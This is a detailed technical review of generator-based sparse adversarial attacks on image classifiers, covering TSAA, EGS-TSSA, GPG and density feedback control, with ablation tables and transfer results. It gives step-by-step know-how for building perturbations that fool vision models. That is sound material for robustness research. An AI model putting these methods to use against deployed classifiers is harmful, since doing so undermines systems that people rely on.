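A magnitude bound is easy to build into a generator. Suppose the raw output at three values is (20, −5, 0.4) and ε is 10. Scaling the whole perturbation, as Poursaeed and colleagues do, gives (10, −2.5, 0.2). Clipping each value, as Naseer and colleagues do, gives (10, −5, 0.4). Multiplying the decoder's output by ε, as He and colleagues do, also works if that output stays between −1 and 1. All three methods enforce the bound for any image and any weights, but none turns a non-zero change into zero.

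A limit on the number of changed pixels is much harder to guarantee. Generators often end in a smooth function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its output is zero only if its input is exactly zero, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it nonzero. To guarantee the limit, a layer would have to map whole ranges of inputs to exactly zero. Within such a range the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and can't indicate whether the pixel should be changed again.

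Leaving a pixel unchanged is even harder when the generator redraws the image, because it must reproduce all three colour values exactly. Baluja and Fischer found that their convolutional networks had trouble recreating edges exactly, because the networks lose detail when they shrink the image internally. Some of the changed pixels are therefore copying errors unrelated to the attack.

Their perturbation networks also change pixels by default, because they compute tanh(x + G(x)), where x is the input image, with values from −1 to 1, and G(x) is the learned change. If G adds nothing, a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.462, a shift of nearly 5 levels on the 0–255 scale. G has to add 0.049 to keep the value at 0.5.

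### Shared weights

A direct attack stores each value of δ separately and can set any of them to zero. A convolutional generator applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it has no separate parameter for each value of δ that could be set to zero. The generator built by He and colleagues accepts images of any size, which it could not do if it had a weight for each pixel.

Suppose the last layer computes each change as wa + b, where a is a feature of the image at that pixel and w and b are the same everywhere. If a is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at three pixels, setting b to −0.5w makes the second change zero, but the other two become −0.3w and 0.4w. Two of the changes can be zero only if w and b are both zero, which makes the third zero as well. Real generators are more flexible because they combine many features over many layers, but they still can't adjust one pixel independently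 of the rest.

This may explain why Baluja and Fischer's convolutional networks left the large empty backgrounds of MNIST digits intact. Blank areas have the same features everywhere, so one setting of the weights can leave them all unchanged. Photographs have few areas this uniform.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer's convolutional networks that redrew the image spread changes over wide regions. A network with fully connected layers, which can give different positions their own weights, preserved more of the original pixels and made large changes in a small region. But that network also output a perturbation instead of a new image, which may matter more than the type of layer. When they trained one of the convolutional designs to output a perturbation, its changes were mostly along the edges or in the corners. They based these observations on pictures and did not count the changed pixels.

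Shared weights do not make sparsity impossible. The generator with which He and colleagues reached a density of 0.46% is also fully convolutional.

### One loss for many images

Training improves a generator's average loss over all its images, not its loss on each one. Suppose a pattern raises the classifier's loss by 0.1 on nine images out of ten and has no effect on the tenth. The average gain is 0.09, so training keeps the pattern, and the generator may change pixels in the tenth image that don't help the attack.

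Generators seem to learn general patterns. Poursaeed and colleagues report that the generator they trained to perturb each image individually converged to simple patterns that change the classifier's answer on most images. When Baluja and Fischer trained their fully connected network to make the classifier answer "soccer ball", it added nearly the same ghostly piece of a ball to every image, including some where the attack failed.

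He et al. tested the effect of averaging by training a separate generator for each test image, using the same architecture. The average density barely changed, at 0.47% compared with 0.46% for the generator trained on the full dataset, but the success rate on the source model, Inception-v3, rose from 61% to 87%. Both versions had a sparsity penalty, so the test doesn't show how much averaging contributes to the density of generators without one.

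A generator gives little control over how many pixels change in each image, partly because the training loss is averaged over images and doesn't set a separate limit for each one.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty on the output fails

An obvious remedy is to add the ℓ1 norm of δ to the loss. An ℓ1 penalty pushes every non-zero value towards zero at the same rate, whereas the push from an ℓ2 penalty weakens as the value shrinks. In direct optimisation, an ℓ1 penalty can produce exact zeros.

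Whether an L1 penalty makes values exactly zero depends on the update. An ordinary gradient step on the penalty subtracts a fixed amount t from each positive value and adds t to each negative one, even if this carries the value past zero. Soft-thresholding also moves each value towards zero by t, but sets it to exactly zero if its size is t or less. It replaces v with sign(v) · max(|v| − t, 0).

The table shows how three values change under both updates with t = 0.04. Of these values, the attack loss depends only on the first, and it pushes that value up by 0.04 at each step, which cancels the penalty.

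| Step | Gradient step | Non-zero values | Soft-thresholding | Non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.30, 0.07, −0.03) | 3 | (0.30, 0.07, −0.03) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.03, 0.01) | 3 | (0.30, 0.03, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.30, −0.01, −0.03) | 3 | (0.30, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.03, 0.01) | 3 | (0.30, 0, 0) | 1 |

With gradient steps, the two useless values keep jumping across zero. Smaller steps would bring them closer to zero, but they would land on it only by chance. Soft-thresholding sets both to zero within two steps and keeps the useful value.

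Soft-thresholding works in a direct attack because the attack updates the values of δ themselves. A generator outputs these values, and training updates its weights instead. The gradient for each value passes back through the network, where it is combined with the gradients from every other pixel and image. An attacker could add soft-thresholding as a last layer to produce exact zeros, but any value below the threshold would then have a gradient of zero, and the number of values above it would still vary from image to image.

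He and colleagues tested the ℓ1 penalty by removing the separate mask from their generator and penalising the perturbation itself. They allowed changes of up to 255 levels, used Inception-v3 as the source model, and compared the result with two other versions:

| Version of the generator | Density | Changed pixels in a 299×299 image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mask, no sparsity penalty | 100% | 89,401 |
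| No mask, ℓ1 penalty on the perturbation | 82.88% | about 74,100 |
| Separate mask, ℓ1 penalty on the mask | 0.46% | about 411 |

Even with the penalty on the perturbation, five in six pixels changed. He and colleagues explain that the penalty makes the values gather around zero, so the perturbation is still dense. The table reports only one result for this version, so a larger penalty might give a lower density. We also don't know how well the perturbation worked, because they didn't study success rates for the two dense versions.

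The generator left about 17% of pixels unchanged, although a smooth output should almost never be exactly zero. Clipping may account for some of them, since a white pixel stays white when the generator adds brightness to it. Rounding to whole colour levels could also erase very small changes.

### Deleting the small changes afterwards

He et al. warn that if most of the changes are small and an attacker deletes them after the generator has run, the resulting image will probably no longer fool the classifier. Suppose the attack needs to raise the loss by 2.5, and the generator makes ten large changes that each add 0.1 and a thousand small ones that each add 0.002. All the changes together add 3.0, which is enough, but the large ones alone add only 1.0.

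This argument assumes that the small changes together have a real effect. If training has pushed them close to zero because they are useless, deleting them may barely weaken the attack. Under a tight magnitude bound, there may be few small changes to delete, because the generator can change almost every pixel by the full ε.

The closest measurement is for rounding the mask rather than the perturbation. He and colleagues got a success rate of 20% on Inception-v3 when they trained with a soft mask and rounded it only afterwards, compared with 61% when training included rounding, at almost the same density (0.47% and 0.46%). A perturbation can therefore lose much of its effect if the generator was not trained with rounding, although deleting small values from δ might do more or less damage.

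### When dense changes become visible

A magnitude bound lets dense generators change flat areas by as much as textured ones, even though noise is easier to see in flat areas. This suggests that their output is easier to see, but none of the density measurements shows how much of the change falls in flat areas.

The decoder, the part of the network that enlarges its internal representation back to full size, can make the changes more noticeable by adding a regular pattern. Many decoders use deconvolution, which spreads each internal value over a small block of pixels. If the blocks are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap at every second pixel, so pixels along a row alternate between receiving contributions from one block and from two. In two dimensions, each pixel receives contributions from one, two or four blocks. Unless the weights compensate, this produces a faint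 checkerboard.

Two of Baluja and Fischer's convolutional networks produced such checkerboards. A third avoided them by enlarging its internal image with ordinary interpolation before each convolution, but its output was too smooth. All three networks removed fine detail from the original photographs and often replaced it with fine adversarial patterns. They redrew the image without a fixed bound on the magnitude of the changes, so these patterns could be stronger than a tight bound would allow.

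People may not notice a generator's changes if the bound is small enough. Xiao and colleagues made AdvGAN images at 299×299 pixels with a bound of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack produced the chosen wrong class on all 100 test images. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds each and picked the one that looked more realistic. They picked the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

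That bound is about a quarter of the 10 levels at which He and colleagues measured the two dense generators, and AdvGAN's discriminator may also have helped. The workers also judged realism after a brief look, which is an easier test to pass than a direct search for changes. Poursaeed and colleagues call their targeted perturbations at 10 levels barely perceptible, but that is their own judgement of the pictures.

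## How can a generator be made to leave most pixels alone?

A generator can leave most pixels unchanged if it produces the locations of the changes separately from their sizes, and if its training penalises only the locations. The sparse generator TSAA ("transferable sparse adversarial attack"), by He and colleagues, works this way. Two later attacks keep TSAA's design. EGS-TSSA, introduced by Ming, Ren and colleagues in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024), adds a limit on where the changes can go. GPG, published by Jiang and colleagues in 2026, instead guides the size of the changes.

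### One encoder, two decoders

TSAA turns an image into a sparse perturbation in four steps:

1. An encoder halves the image's width and height three times, so a 224×224 image becomes a 28×28 grid of features. Six further blocks of layers process this grid.
2. One decoder enlarges the grid to full size and outputs three numbers per pixel. Multiplying them by the magnitude bound ε gives r, the proposed change to each colour value.
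3. Another decoder, with the same layers, outputs one number between 0 and 1 per pixel. These numbers form the soft mask s.
4. The program rounds s at a threshold of 0.5 to get the hard mask m, then adds r ⊙ m to the image.

The mask has one value per pixel, so it switches all three colour channels on or off together. A soft value of 0.5 or less leaves the pixel unchanged, whatever the value of r there, so the generator doesn't have to output an exact zero.

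### Training through the rounding step

Rounding the whole mask would make its gradient zero, so TSAA rounds only some of it during training. At each step, it rounds each pixel's mask value with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After training, it rounds every value.

The table follows four pixels through one training step. Its last two columns refer to the terms of the training loss.

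| Soft value | Coin | Mask value in this step | Mask value after training | Do the attack and sparsity terms adjust it? | Pull from the rounding term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Round | 1 | 1 | No | Towards 1 |
| 0.6 | Leave soft | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | None |
| 0.4 | Round | 0 | 0 | No | Towards 0 |
| 0.2 | Leave soft | 0.2 | 0 | Yes | None |

He and colleagues contradict themselves on which mask values the gradient can adjust. They write that they block the gradient where the mask is rounded, but in the next sentence they say that it can't pass where the mask is not rounded. The table follows the first statement, which is almost certainly correct, because rounded values have a zero derivative anyway and blocking the unrounded ones too would leave the mask decoder with nothing to learn from. The version trained without rounding still learned to change only 0.47% of the pixels. Ming and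 colleagues use the same technique and state that training updates the unrounded values.

### Three terms in the loss

The training loss is L_attack + λ‖m‖₁ + λ_q‖s − m‖₂, where λ is the sparsity coefficient and λ_q weights the rounding term.

The attack term is the source model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, with a minimum of zero. If the scores are 7 and 5.5, the term is 1.5. For a targeted attack, it is the highest score among the classes other than the target minus the target's score.

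The sparsity term is the sum of the mask values, since none is negative. It pushes every soft value down with the same strength, λ, while the attack term pushes a value up if changing that pixel would help the attack. Suppose the gradient predicts that switching a pixel fully on would lower the attack loss by 0.005. Training then tends to raise the pixel's mask value if λ is 0.001 and to lower it if λ is 0.01. So λ is roughly the amount by which changing a pixel must lower the attack loss for training to favor the change. This threshold is only approximate because pixels and images share the generator's weights.

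This penalty doesn't act on r, so a pixel that stays on can still change by up to ε. The ℓ1 penalty on the perturbation itself, which left 82.88% of the pixels changed, also shrinks the useful changes.

Once the source model misclassifies an image, the attack term is zero and nothing opposes the sparsity penalty for that image. Training can then keep restoring pixels to their original values until the model is close to classifying the image correctly again. This may hurt transfer, because an image that only just fools the source model has little margin for fooling another.

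The rounding term measures the distance between the soft mask and the partly rounded one. Values left soft add nothing to this distance, while the term pulls each rounded value towards the 0 or 1 it was rounded to. This is meant to bring the soft mask so close to a hard one that rounding all its values after training changes little.

### Removing the parts one at a time

He et al. retrained the generator without some of these parts, using Inception-v3 as the source model and allowing changes of up to 255 levels. The last four columns give the percentage of images that fooled each model.

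| Version | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.46% | 61.2 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 46.2 |
| No rounding during training | 0.47% | 19.9 | 29.1 | 50.9 | 21.4 |
| Straight-through estimator | 3.26% | 39.3 | 50.1 | 71.4 | 38.2 |
| No rounding term | 0.93% | 53.0 | 51.9 | 76.0 | 40.9 |
| Separate generator for each image | 0.47% | 87.1 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 23.3 |

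The version without rounding during training probably does worse because a soft mask lets it avoid the sparsity penalty. A mask value of 0.1 with a proposed change of 200 levels alters a pixel by 20 levels, at a tenth of the penalty for a pixel that is fully on. Rounding the mask after training removes all of these small changes. Random rounding during training removes about half of them at every step, so the generator can't rely on them.

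This version also loses the rounding term, because the term is zero when nothing is rounded. Random rounding seems to matter more than the term, since removing only the term lowered the rate on Inception-v3 only to 53%. However, the version without the term changed twice as many pixels, which may have kept its rate higher.

The straight-through estimator is a common way to train networks with rounded values. It rounds every value when it computes the output, but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded. The full method beat it on all four models while changing a seventh as many pixels. A larger sparsity coefficient might have brought the estimator's density down to 0.46%, but its success rates would probably have fallen further.

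The separate generators had a higher success rate on the source model but did worse on all three unseen models. This supports He and colleagues' view that training on many images helps transfer.

The full method fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the source model it had trained on. The same happened when ResNet-50 was the source, with fooling rates of 86% on VGG-16 and 79% on ResNet-50 itself. A high transfer rate can therefore be due as much to the target being easy to fool as to the strength of the attack.

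### Are the other pixels redundant?

He and colleagues also varied the sparsity coefficient, this time with a magnitude bound of 10 levels, and compared the results with those of two dense generators. Inception-v3 was again the source model.

| Generator | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | 99.91% | 98.1 | 89.0 | 95.9 | 83.8 |
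| Poursaeed and colleagues | 98.98% | 91.6 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.000005 | 39.26% | 99.1 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.00001 | 27.54% | 97.8 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 54.3 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.0001 | 14.47% | 87.7 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| TSAA, λ = 0.0002 | 7.98% | 71.4 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 20.6 |

They conclude from the first TSAA row that dense attacks change some pixels unnecessarily, and that sparse perturbations can transfer as well as dense ones. The results at 39% density support this reasonably well. TSAA beats Poursaeed and colleagues' generator on every model, but trails Naseer and colleagues' by two to seven points on the unseen models.

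The claim fails at lower densities. Going from 39% to 28% removes three in ten of the changed pixels, which lowers the fooling rate by about one percentage point on the source model, Inception-v3, but by 16 points on ResNet-50 and 22 on DenseNet-161. The removed pixels therefore mattered mainly for fooling other models. At 8% density, the rate on ResNet-50 is 33%, well under half of what either dense generator achieves. He et al. note that the number of changed pixels affects transfer when the budget is small.

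Even at 39%, the comparison doesn't show that an attacker could delete 60% of a dense generator's changes, because TSAA learned a different perturbation with its own architecture and loss. A cleaner test would compare TSAA with the same generator trained without a sparsity penalty at the same bound.

Song and Jung tested more directly whether training drops useful pixels. They followed a GPG generator, which has the same kind of mask, as it trained with fixed sparsity coefficients. With each pass through the training images, the generator stopped changing 31–44% of the pixels it had been changing and chose others. They switched the dropped pixels back on and measured the average success rate on ten unseen models, then repeated the test with the same number of random pixels instead.

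At the end of training, when the density was 11.7%, restoring the dropped pixels raised the success rate by 6.3 points, while adding random pixels raised it by 0.9. The difference between the two gains was at least 4.7 points after every measured pass. By the end of training, the generator was discarding pixels that helped the attack, although this result comes from a single run.

Like SparseFool and GreedyFool, TSAA needs far fewer pixels when the magnitude bound is looser. When ε was raised from 10 to 255 levels, it fooled ResNet-50 on 64% of images, up from 45%, and changed 0.46% of the pixels, down from 14.47%. Its success rate on its source model fell from 88% to 61%.

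### Confining changes to important regions

TSAA's loss limits how many pixels change but not where they are. Ming and colleagues noticed that the changed pixels form very different patterns depending on the source model, and argue that this hurts transfer. They expect different classifiers to rely on overlapping parts of an image, so changes there should fool more of them.

EGS-TSSA finds these parts using the source model:

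1. It takes the feature maps from one of the model's intermediate layers, weights each map by its gradients, adds them together and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The result is a class activation map.
2. It divides the image into square blocks, 13×13 pixels for Inception-v3 and 8×8 for ResNet-50. Each block's importance is the ℓ2 norm of the map's values inside it.
3. It keeps the 60% of blocks with the highest importance, or about 317 of 529 blocks for Inception-v3.
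4. When it rounds the mask, it sets every value outside these blocks to zero.

The ℓ2 norm ignores signs, so a block with strongly negative values in the map ranks as high as one with strongly positive values. The map depends on the image, so the attacker needs the source model as well as the trained generator to make each perturbation.

The "exact group sparsity" in the paper's title refers to the number of blocks. The generator may change any number of pixels inside the allowed blocks, so the block limit only guarantees a density of at most about 60%. Below that, the density depends on the sparsity coefficient.

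During training, EGS-TSSA also leaves some mask values soft at random, and these can lie outside the allowed blocks. Ming and colleagues tried a "hard" version of the rounding term, which acts only inside the blocks, and a "soft" version, which also pushes mask values outside them towards zero. The soft version transferred at least as well as the hard one in every test that compared them on convolutional networks.

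With a large sparsity coefficient, training was unstable at first, and the whole mask fell to zero within a few steps. The generator then has little to learn from, because the attack gradient reaches r only where the mask is above zero. Ming and colleagues therefore start with no sparsity penalty and a weak rounding term, then add the penalty and make the rounding term much stronger.

The next table compares TSAA with the soft version of EGS-TSSA. The transfer rates are averages over three unseen convolutional networks.

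| Source model | Magnitude bound (levels) | Density, TSAA / EGS-TSSA | Success on source, TSAA / EGS-TSSA | Mean transfer rate, TSAA / EGS-TSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10 | 14.47% / 14.14% | 87.7% / 91.7% | 41.6% / 48.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 255 | 0.46% / 0.45% | 61.2% / 72.0% | 65.3% / 67.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 10.52% / 10.52% | 72.9% / 91.3% | 33.3% / 39.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 255 | 0.59% / 0.59% | 79.0% / 84.1% | 57.4% / 62.1% |

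EGS-TSSA's average rate is two to six points higher than TSAA's in all four settings, but it does not lead on every model. With ResNet-50 as the source and a bound of 10 levels, its rate on DenseNet-161 was 45%, compared with 51% for TSAA.

The gain was much larger in a targeted attack. With Inception-v3 as the source model and "bubble" as the target class, the average transfer rate rose from 8% to 38% at almost the same density. This may be because many kinds of perturbation can cause an arbitrary error, while making an unseen model predict a particular class depends more on changing the object in the image.

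Neither generator transferred well to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches before processing it. With Inception-v3 as the source and changes of up to 255 levels, the average rate on four transformers was 16% for TSAA and 18% for EGS-TSSA. Ming and colleagues suggest that dividing the image breaks up the structure of the perturbation.

Ming and colleagues also tested the perturbations on three models that do a different task, labeling every pixel in an image with the kind of object it belongs to. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 65% to 38% with TSAA and to 37% with EGS-TSSA, when both had trained against Inception-v3.

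### Guiding the size of the changes

Gradient perturbation guidance (GPG), as Song and Jung describe it, trains the generator's proposed changes, r, to resemble perturbations that PGD makes for particular classes. It keeps the mask and the sparsity penalty.

This guidance could help because TSAA gives the magnitude decoder little training signal. The attack gradient reaches r only where the mask is above zero, and it vanishes once the source model misclassifies the image. A PGD perturbation provides a direction for every pixel, including those where the mask is zero.

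Song and Jung trained all three generators against ResNet-50 with a bound of 10 levels, aiming for a density of 10%. They tested the generators on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted success only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. One of the five unseen convolutional networks, Wide ResNet-50, is a wider version of the source model, so the table also gives the average without it.

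| Generator | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Five convolutional networks | Four, without Wide ResNet-50 | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.4% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.8% | 29.2% | 27.7% | 8.9% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.7% | 33.0% | 27.6% | 9.1% |

GPG's lead over EGS-TSSA on convolutional networks comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, which GPG fooled on 55% of images and EGS-TSSA on 35%. On the other four networks the two do equally well, even though GPG changes more pixels. Guidance from PGD may therefore help mostly against models closely related to the source model.

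Small differences between these generators are weak evidence that one is better, because results for the same method vary widely between papers. With ResNet-50 as the source and a bound of 10 levels, He and colleagues report that TSAA fooled DenseNet-161 on 51% of images, while Song and Jung report 29% at a similar density. Ming and colleagues found that the region limit lowered the fooling rate on DenseNet-161 by six points, but Song and Jung found that the limit raised it by three. Their training schedules and test images differed, which may explain some of the gap.

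### When the region limit helps

The region limit seems to help partly by reducing the number of pixels changed. Song and Jung also scored the attacks under a stricter rule that counts a success only if the perturbation changes at most 10% of the image's pixels. Averaged over the ten unseen models, EGS-TSSA succeeded on 9.5% of images, GPG on 8.0% and TSAA on 6.4%.

About two points of EGS-TSSA's three-point lead over TSAA came from keeping more images within the budget (49%, compared with 37% for TSAA), and about one point came from fooling the models more often on the same images. So most of the advantage under this rule came from changing fewer pixels rather than choosing better pixels to change.

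Limiting the attack to certain blocks can also hinder it. When Song and Jung adjusted the sparsity coefficient throughout training to hold the average density near 10%, TSAA's transfer rate on the five convolutional networks rose from 25% to 41%, while EGS-TSSA's rose only from 29.2% to 29.5%. They argue that the adjustment helps a generator find better pixels, but that EGS-TSSA can't use those outside its allowed blocks.

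To check this, they combined the masks from successive passes through the training images and tested the perturbations with and without the block limit. Removing the limit raised the average success rate from 16.7% to 25.4% for the generator with the adjusted coefficient, and from 17.2% to 22.4% for the one with fixed coefficients. Some of each increase may come from changing more pixels. But the adjusted generator did no better than the other within the allowed blocks, so its advantage came from the pixels that the limit excludes.

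## Can a generator be held to a chosen number of pixels?

Training can hold a generator close to a chosen average density, but individual images can still exceed it. Song and Jung's Density Feedback Control (DFC) raises or lowers the sparsity coefficient after each pass through the training images. It brought three generators to within one percentage point of an average density of 10%. Keeping only the k pixels with the highest mask scores would cap every image at k changed pixels, but training a generator that way is hard.

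### Why a fixed coefficient doesn't fix the density

The density depends on how many pixels there are for which changing the pixel lowers the attack loss by more than about λ, the sparsity coefficient. That number varies with the source model, the magnitude bound and what the generator has learned so far, so an attacker can't work out the density from λ in advance.

There is no simple rule for adjusting λ either. In the tests by He and colleagues, doubling λ from 0.000005 to 0.00001 cut TSAA's density by 30%, while doubling it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 cut it by 45%. Song and Jung needed very different values to bring three generators near 10% against the same source model. They trained each one for three epochs without a penalty, then for twelve with these coefficients:

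| Generator | λ in epochs 4–12 | λ in epochs 13–15 | Final density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 10.86% |
| EGS-TSSA | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 10.22% |
| GPG | 0.0001 | 0.00021 | 11.69% |

TSAA's last coefficient is ten times EGS-TSSA's, yet the two generators end at similar densities.

The density also changes while λ stays the same. GPG's density was 18.0% after epoch 6, 16.5% after epoch 8, 17.5% after epoch 9 and 15.4% after epoch 12. More than doubling λ then lowered it to 12.0% in one epoch.

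A large λ can also leave the mask empty, as it did for EGS-TSSA, but Ming and colleagues found that a small λ never made the perturbation sparse enough.

### Adjusting the coefficient from the measured density

DFC leaves the generator and its loss as they are and changes only λ. After a short warm-up without a penalty, it repeats four steps:

1. Train for one epoch with λ unchanged, and record the share of pixels that each hard mask switches on. The average over all the training images is the measured density ρ.
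2. Compute the normalised error, e = (ρ − ρ*)/ρ*, where ρ* is the target density.
3. Update a velocity v, which starts at zero, to (1 − c)v + κe. The gain κ sets the size of each correction, and the damping c, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the old velocity to discard.
4. Add the new velocity to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

Unlike the sparsity term in the loss, the feedback doesn't need a gradient, so it can use the hard mask, which determines how many pixels change. Training already computes these masks, so measuring their density adds almost no computation.

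The table gives a worked example over three epochs, with a target of 10%, an initial coefficient and gain of 0.0001, and damping of 0.5. The last column uses the same densities but sets damping to 1.

| Epoch | Measured density | Error e | Velocity v | New λ | New λ if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00035 | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 5% | −0.5 | −0.000025 | 0.000325 | 0.0002 |

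After epoch 2, the density is only half the target, but the penalty λ still rises when it should already be falling. This is because the remaining half of the old velocity (0.0001) outweighs the new correction (−0.00005). With damping of 1, none of the old velocity remains and λ falls at once.

The error is also asymmetric. At a target of 10%, it ranges from −1 when no pixels change to 9 when they all do. If the first controlled epoch had a density of 100%, λ would jump from 0.0001 to 0.001. With damping of 1, λ would then take nine epochs with an empty mask to return to 0.0001.

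The method doesn't require knowing which λ gives which density. As long as a higher λ lowers the density, errors in the density move λ in the right direction, and λ can settle only when the density is on target or λ has reached zero.

The attacker still has to choose the starting coefficient. Song and Jung started GPG and EGS-TSSA at 0.0001, but TSAA's density fell to zero after the warm-up at that value, so they lowered the starting value for TSAA to 0.00005. This also cut the gain κ by a factor of ten, because they set κ to the starting coefficient rounded down to a power of ten. The starting value alone may not have caused the failure, since TSAA trained successfully at a fixed 0.00015 after a longer warm-up.

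### How close the average comes to the target

With damping of 0.5, the final densities were 10.82% for GPG, 9.99% for TSAA and 10.89% for EGS-TSSA. Compared with the fixed coefficients, feedback brought GPG and TSAA closer to the target but moved EGS-TSSA further from it. The main advantage of feedback is that the attacker doesn't have to retune λ between stages, although TSAA needed a second try at the starting value.

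Song and Jung also trained GPG with three levels of damping. The table gives its density on the ImageNet validation images after selected epochs.

| Epoch | Fixed coefficient | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 16.5% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 12 | 15.4% | 12.8% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| 13 | 12.0% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
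| 14 | 11.9% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 11.7% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 10.2% |

Lower damping makes the density swing further, as the worked example suggests. With damping at 0.25, the density fell to half the target, rose to 15.6% and ended more than one point from the target. At 0.5, it ended within one point but was still moving, and stopping one epoch earlier would have left it outside that range, at 12.3%. At 1, it stayed within one point of the target from epoch 8 onwards.

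Memory therefore seems to hurt the accuracy of the density more than it helps. It also did little to improve the attack, whose average success on unseen models was 27.8% with damping of 0.5 and 27.7% with damping of 1. However, each setting had only one training run.

All the tests used one source model (ResNet-50), one dataset (ImageNet) and one target density (10%, which is still thousands of pixels per image). At a target of a few hundred pixels, the same feedback might easily overshoot and empty the mask, but Song and Jung didn't test this.

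### The average and the single image

With fixed coefficients, GPG and TSAA came close to an average of 10%, but more than 60% of their perturbations exceeded it.

Song and Jung compared the generators with two direct attacks that enforce a pixel budget for each image, Croce and Hein's PGD0 (a version of PGD) and Zhong and Liu's sPGD, which has two variants in the comparison. They used Song and Jung's stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if it stays within the budget for that image. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over ten unseen models.

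| Attack | At most 10% of pixels | At most 11% | At most 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 12.82 | 13.12 | 13.65 |
| sPGD, weaker variant | 10.06 | 10.36 | 10.75 |
| sPGD, better variant | 13.60 | 14.25 | 14.81 |
| GPG | 7.95 | 10.81 | 13.51 |
| GPG with feedback | 13.74 | 16.82 | 19.63 |
| TSAA | 6.41 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| TSAA with feedback | 15.72 | 19.25 | 22.19 |
| EGS-TSSA | 9.48 | 11.57 | 13.43 |
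| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 8.96 | 11.16 | 13.30 |

At 10%, all three generators with fixed coefficients do worse than PGD0 and both variants of sPGD, though EGS-TSSA comes close to the weaker variant. With feedback, TSAA beats the better variant of sPGD by about two points. GPG's lead of 0.14 points is too small to mean much, especially since the direct attacks ran on a sample of 5,000 images and the generators on all 50,000.

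Raising the pixel budget from 10% to 12% adds less than one point for PGD0 but more than five for GPG with a fixed coefficient. The direct attacks ran again at each budget and gained only from the extra pixels. The generators' perturbations stayed the same, but more of them fell within the limit, so many had been only slightly over it.

Feedback on the average leaves much of this problem unsolved. With feedback, GPG and TSAA fooled the ten models on about 28% and 27% of images when there was no limit for each image, but on only 14% and 16% under the 10% limit.

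Song and Jung suggest feeding back an upper quantile of the densities instead of their average. With the 95th percentile, for example, the goal would be to keep 95% of the training images within the budget. The other 5% could still exceed it, and so could new images that differ from the training set.

A simpler remedy would be to set a lower target for the average. With a target of 8%, more images would fall below 10%, but the generator could change fewer pixels in each image. The comparison above doesn't include such a generator, so it may understate what generators can do under a strict budget.

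### Fewer pixels or better ones?

Feedback could raise success within the budget by bringing more images under the limit or by fooling the models more often on the same images. Song and Jung split the gain into a density part and a success part. Each image contributes according to what changed between the two versions of the generator:

| With a fixed coefficient | With feedback | Density part | Success part |
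|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the model, over budget | Fools the model, within budget | 1 | 0 |
| Fails, within budget | Fools the model, within budget | 0 | 1 |
| Fails, over budget | Fools the model, within budget | ½ | ½ |

Changes in the opposite direction count as negative. If b is 1 when the image is within the budget and s is 1 when the model is fooled, the density part is the change in b times the average of the two values of s. The success part is the change in s times the average of the two values of b. For every image, the two parts add up exactly to the change in the score.

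| Generator | Total change (points) | Density part | Success part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | +5.8 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| TSAA | +9.3 | +3.8 | +5.5 |
| EGS-TSSA | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

For GPG and TSAA, the density part depends partly on where each training run happened to end. Both had a lower average density with feedback, but better manual tuning might have achieved the same. The success part is better evidence that feedback leads to stronger perturbations. On images where both versions of TSAA stayed within the budget, feedback raised the success rate from 19% to 32%. On images where only the version with feedback stayed within the budget, and therefore changed fewer pixels, the rate rose from 18% to 34%.

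The improvement did not extend to every model. GPG's success part was negative on four of the ten: Inception-v3, VGG-16 and two transformers, Swin-T and Twins-S.

Feedback may help because it lowers λ once the density falls below the target, which lets the generator add useful pixels. After epoch 11, GPG fooled the unseen models on 27% of images at a density of 9.9% with feedback, and on 23% at a density of 15.3% with a fixed coefficient. The fixed-coefficient version then approached the target by raising λ, which cut its success rate from 25% to 20% in one epoch.

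This doesn't show that the improvement comes from measuring the density. A preset schedule that starts with a high λ and then lowers it might work just as well, but Song and Jung didn't include one for GPG or TSAA.

EGS-TSSA doesn't benefit from feedback because the better pixels that feedback helps find lie outside its allowed blocks. The block limit helped TSAA with a fixed coefficient, mostly by bringing more images within the budget. Feedback already does that, and adding the block limit to it lowered success by 6.8 points, 5.2 of which came from the success part.

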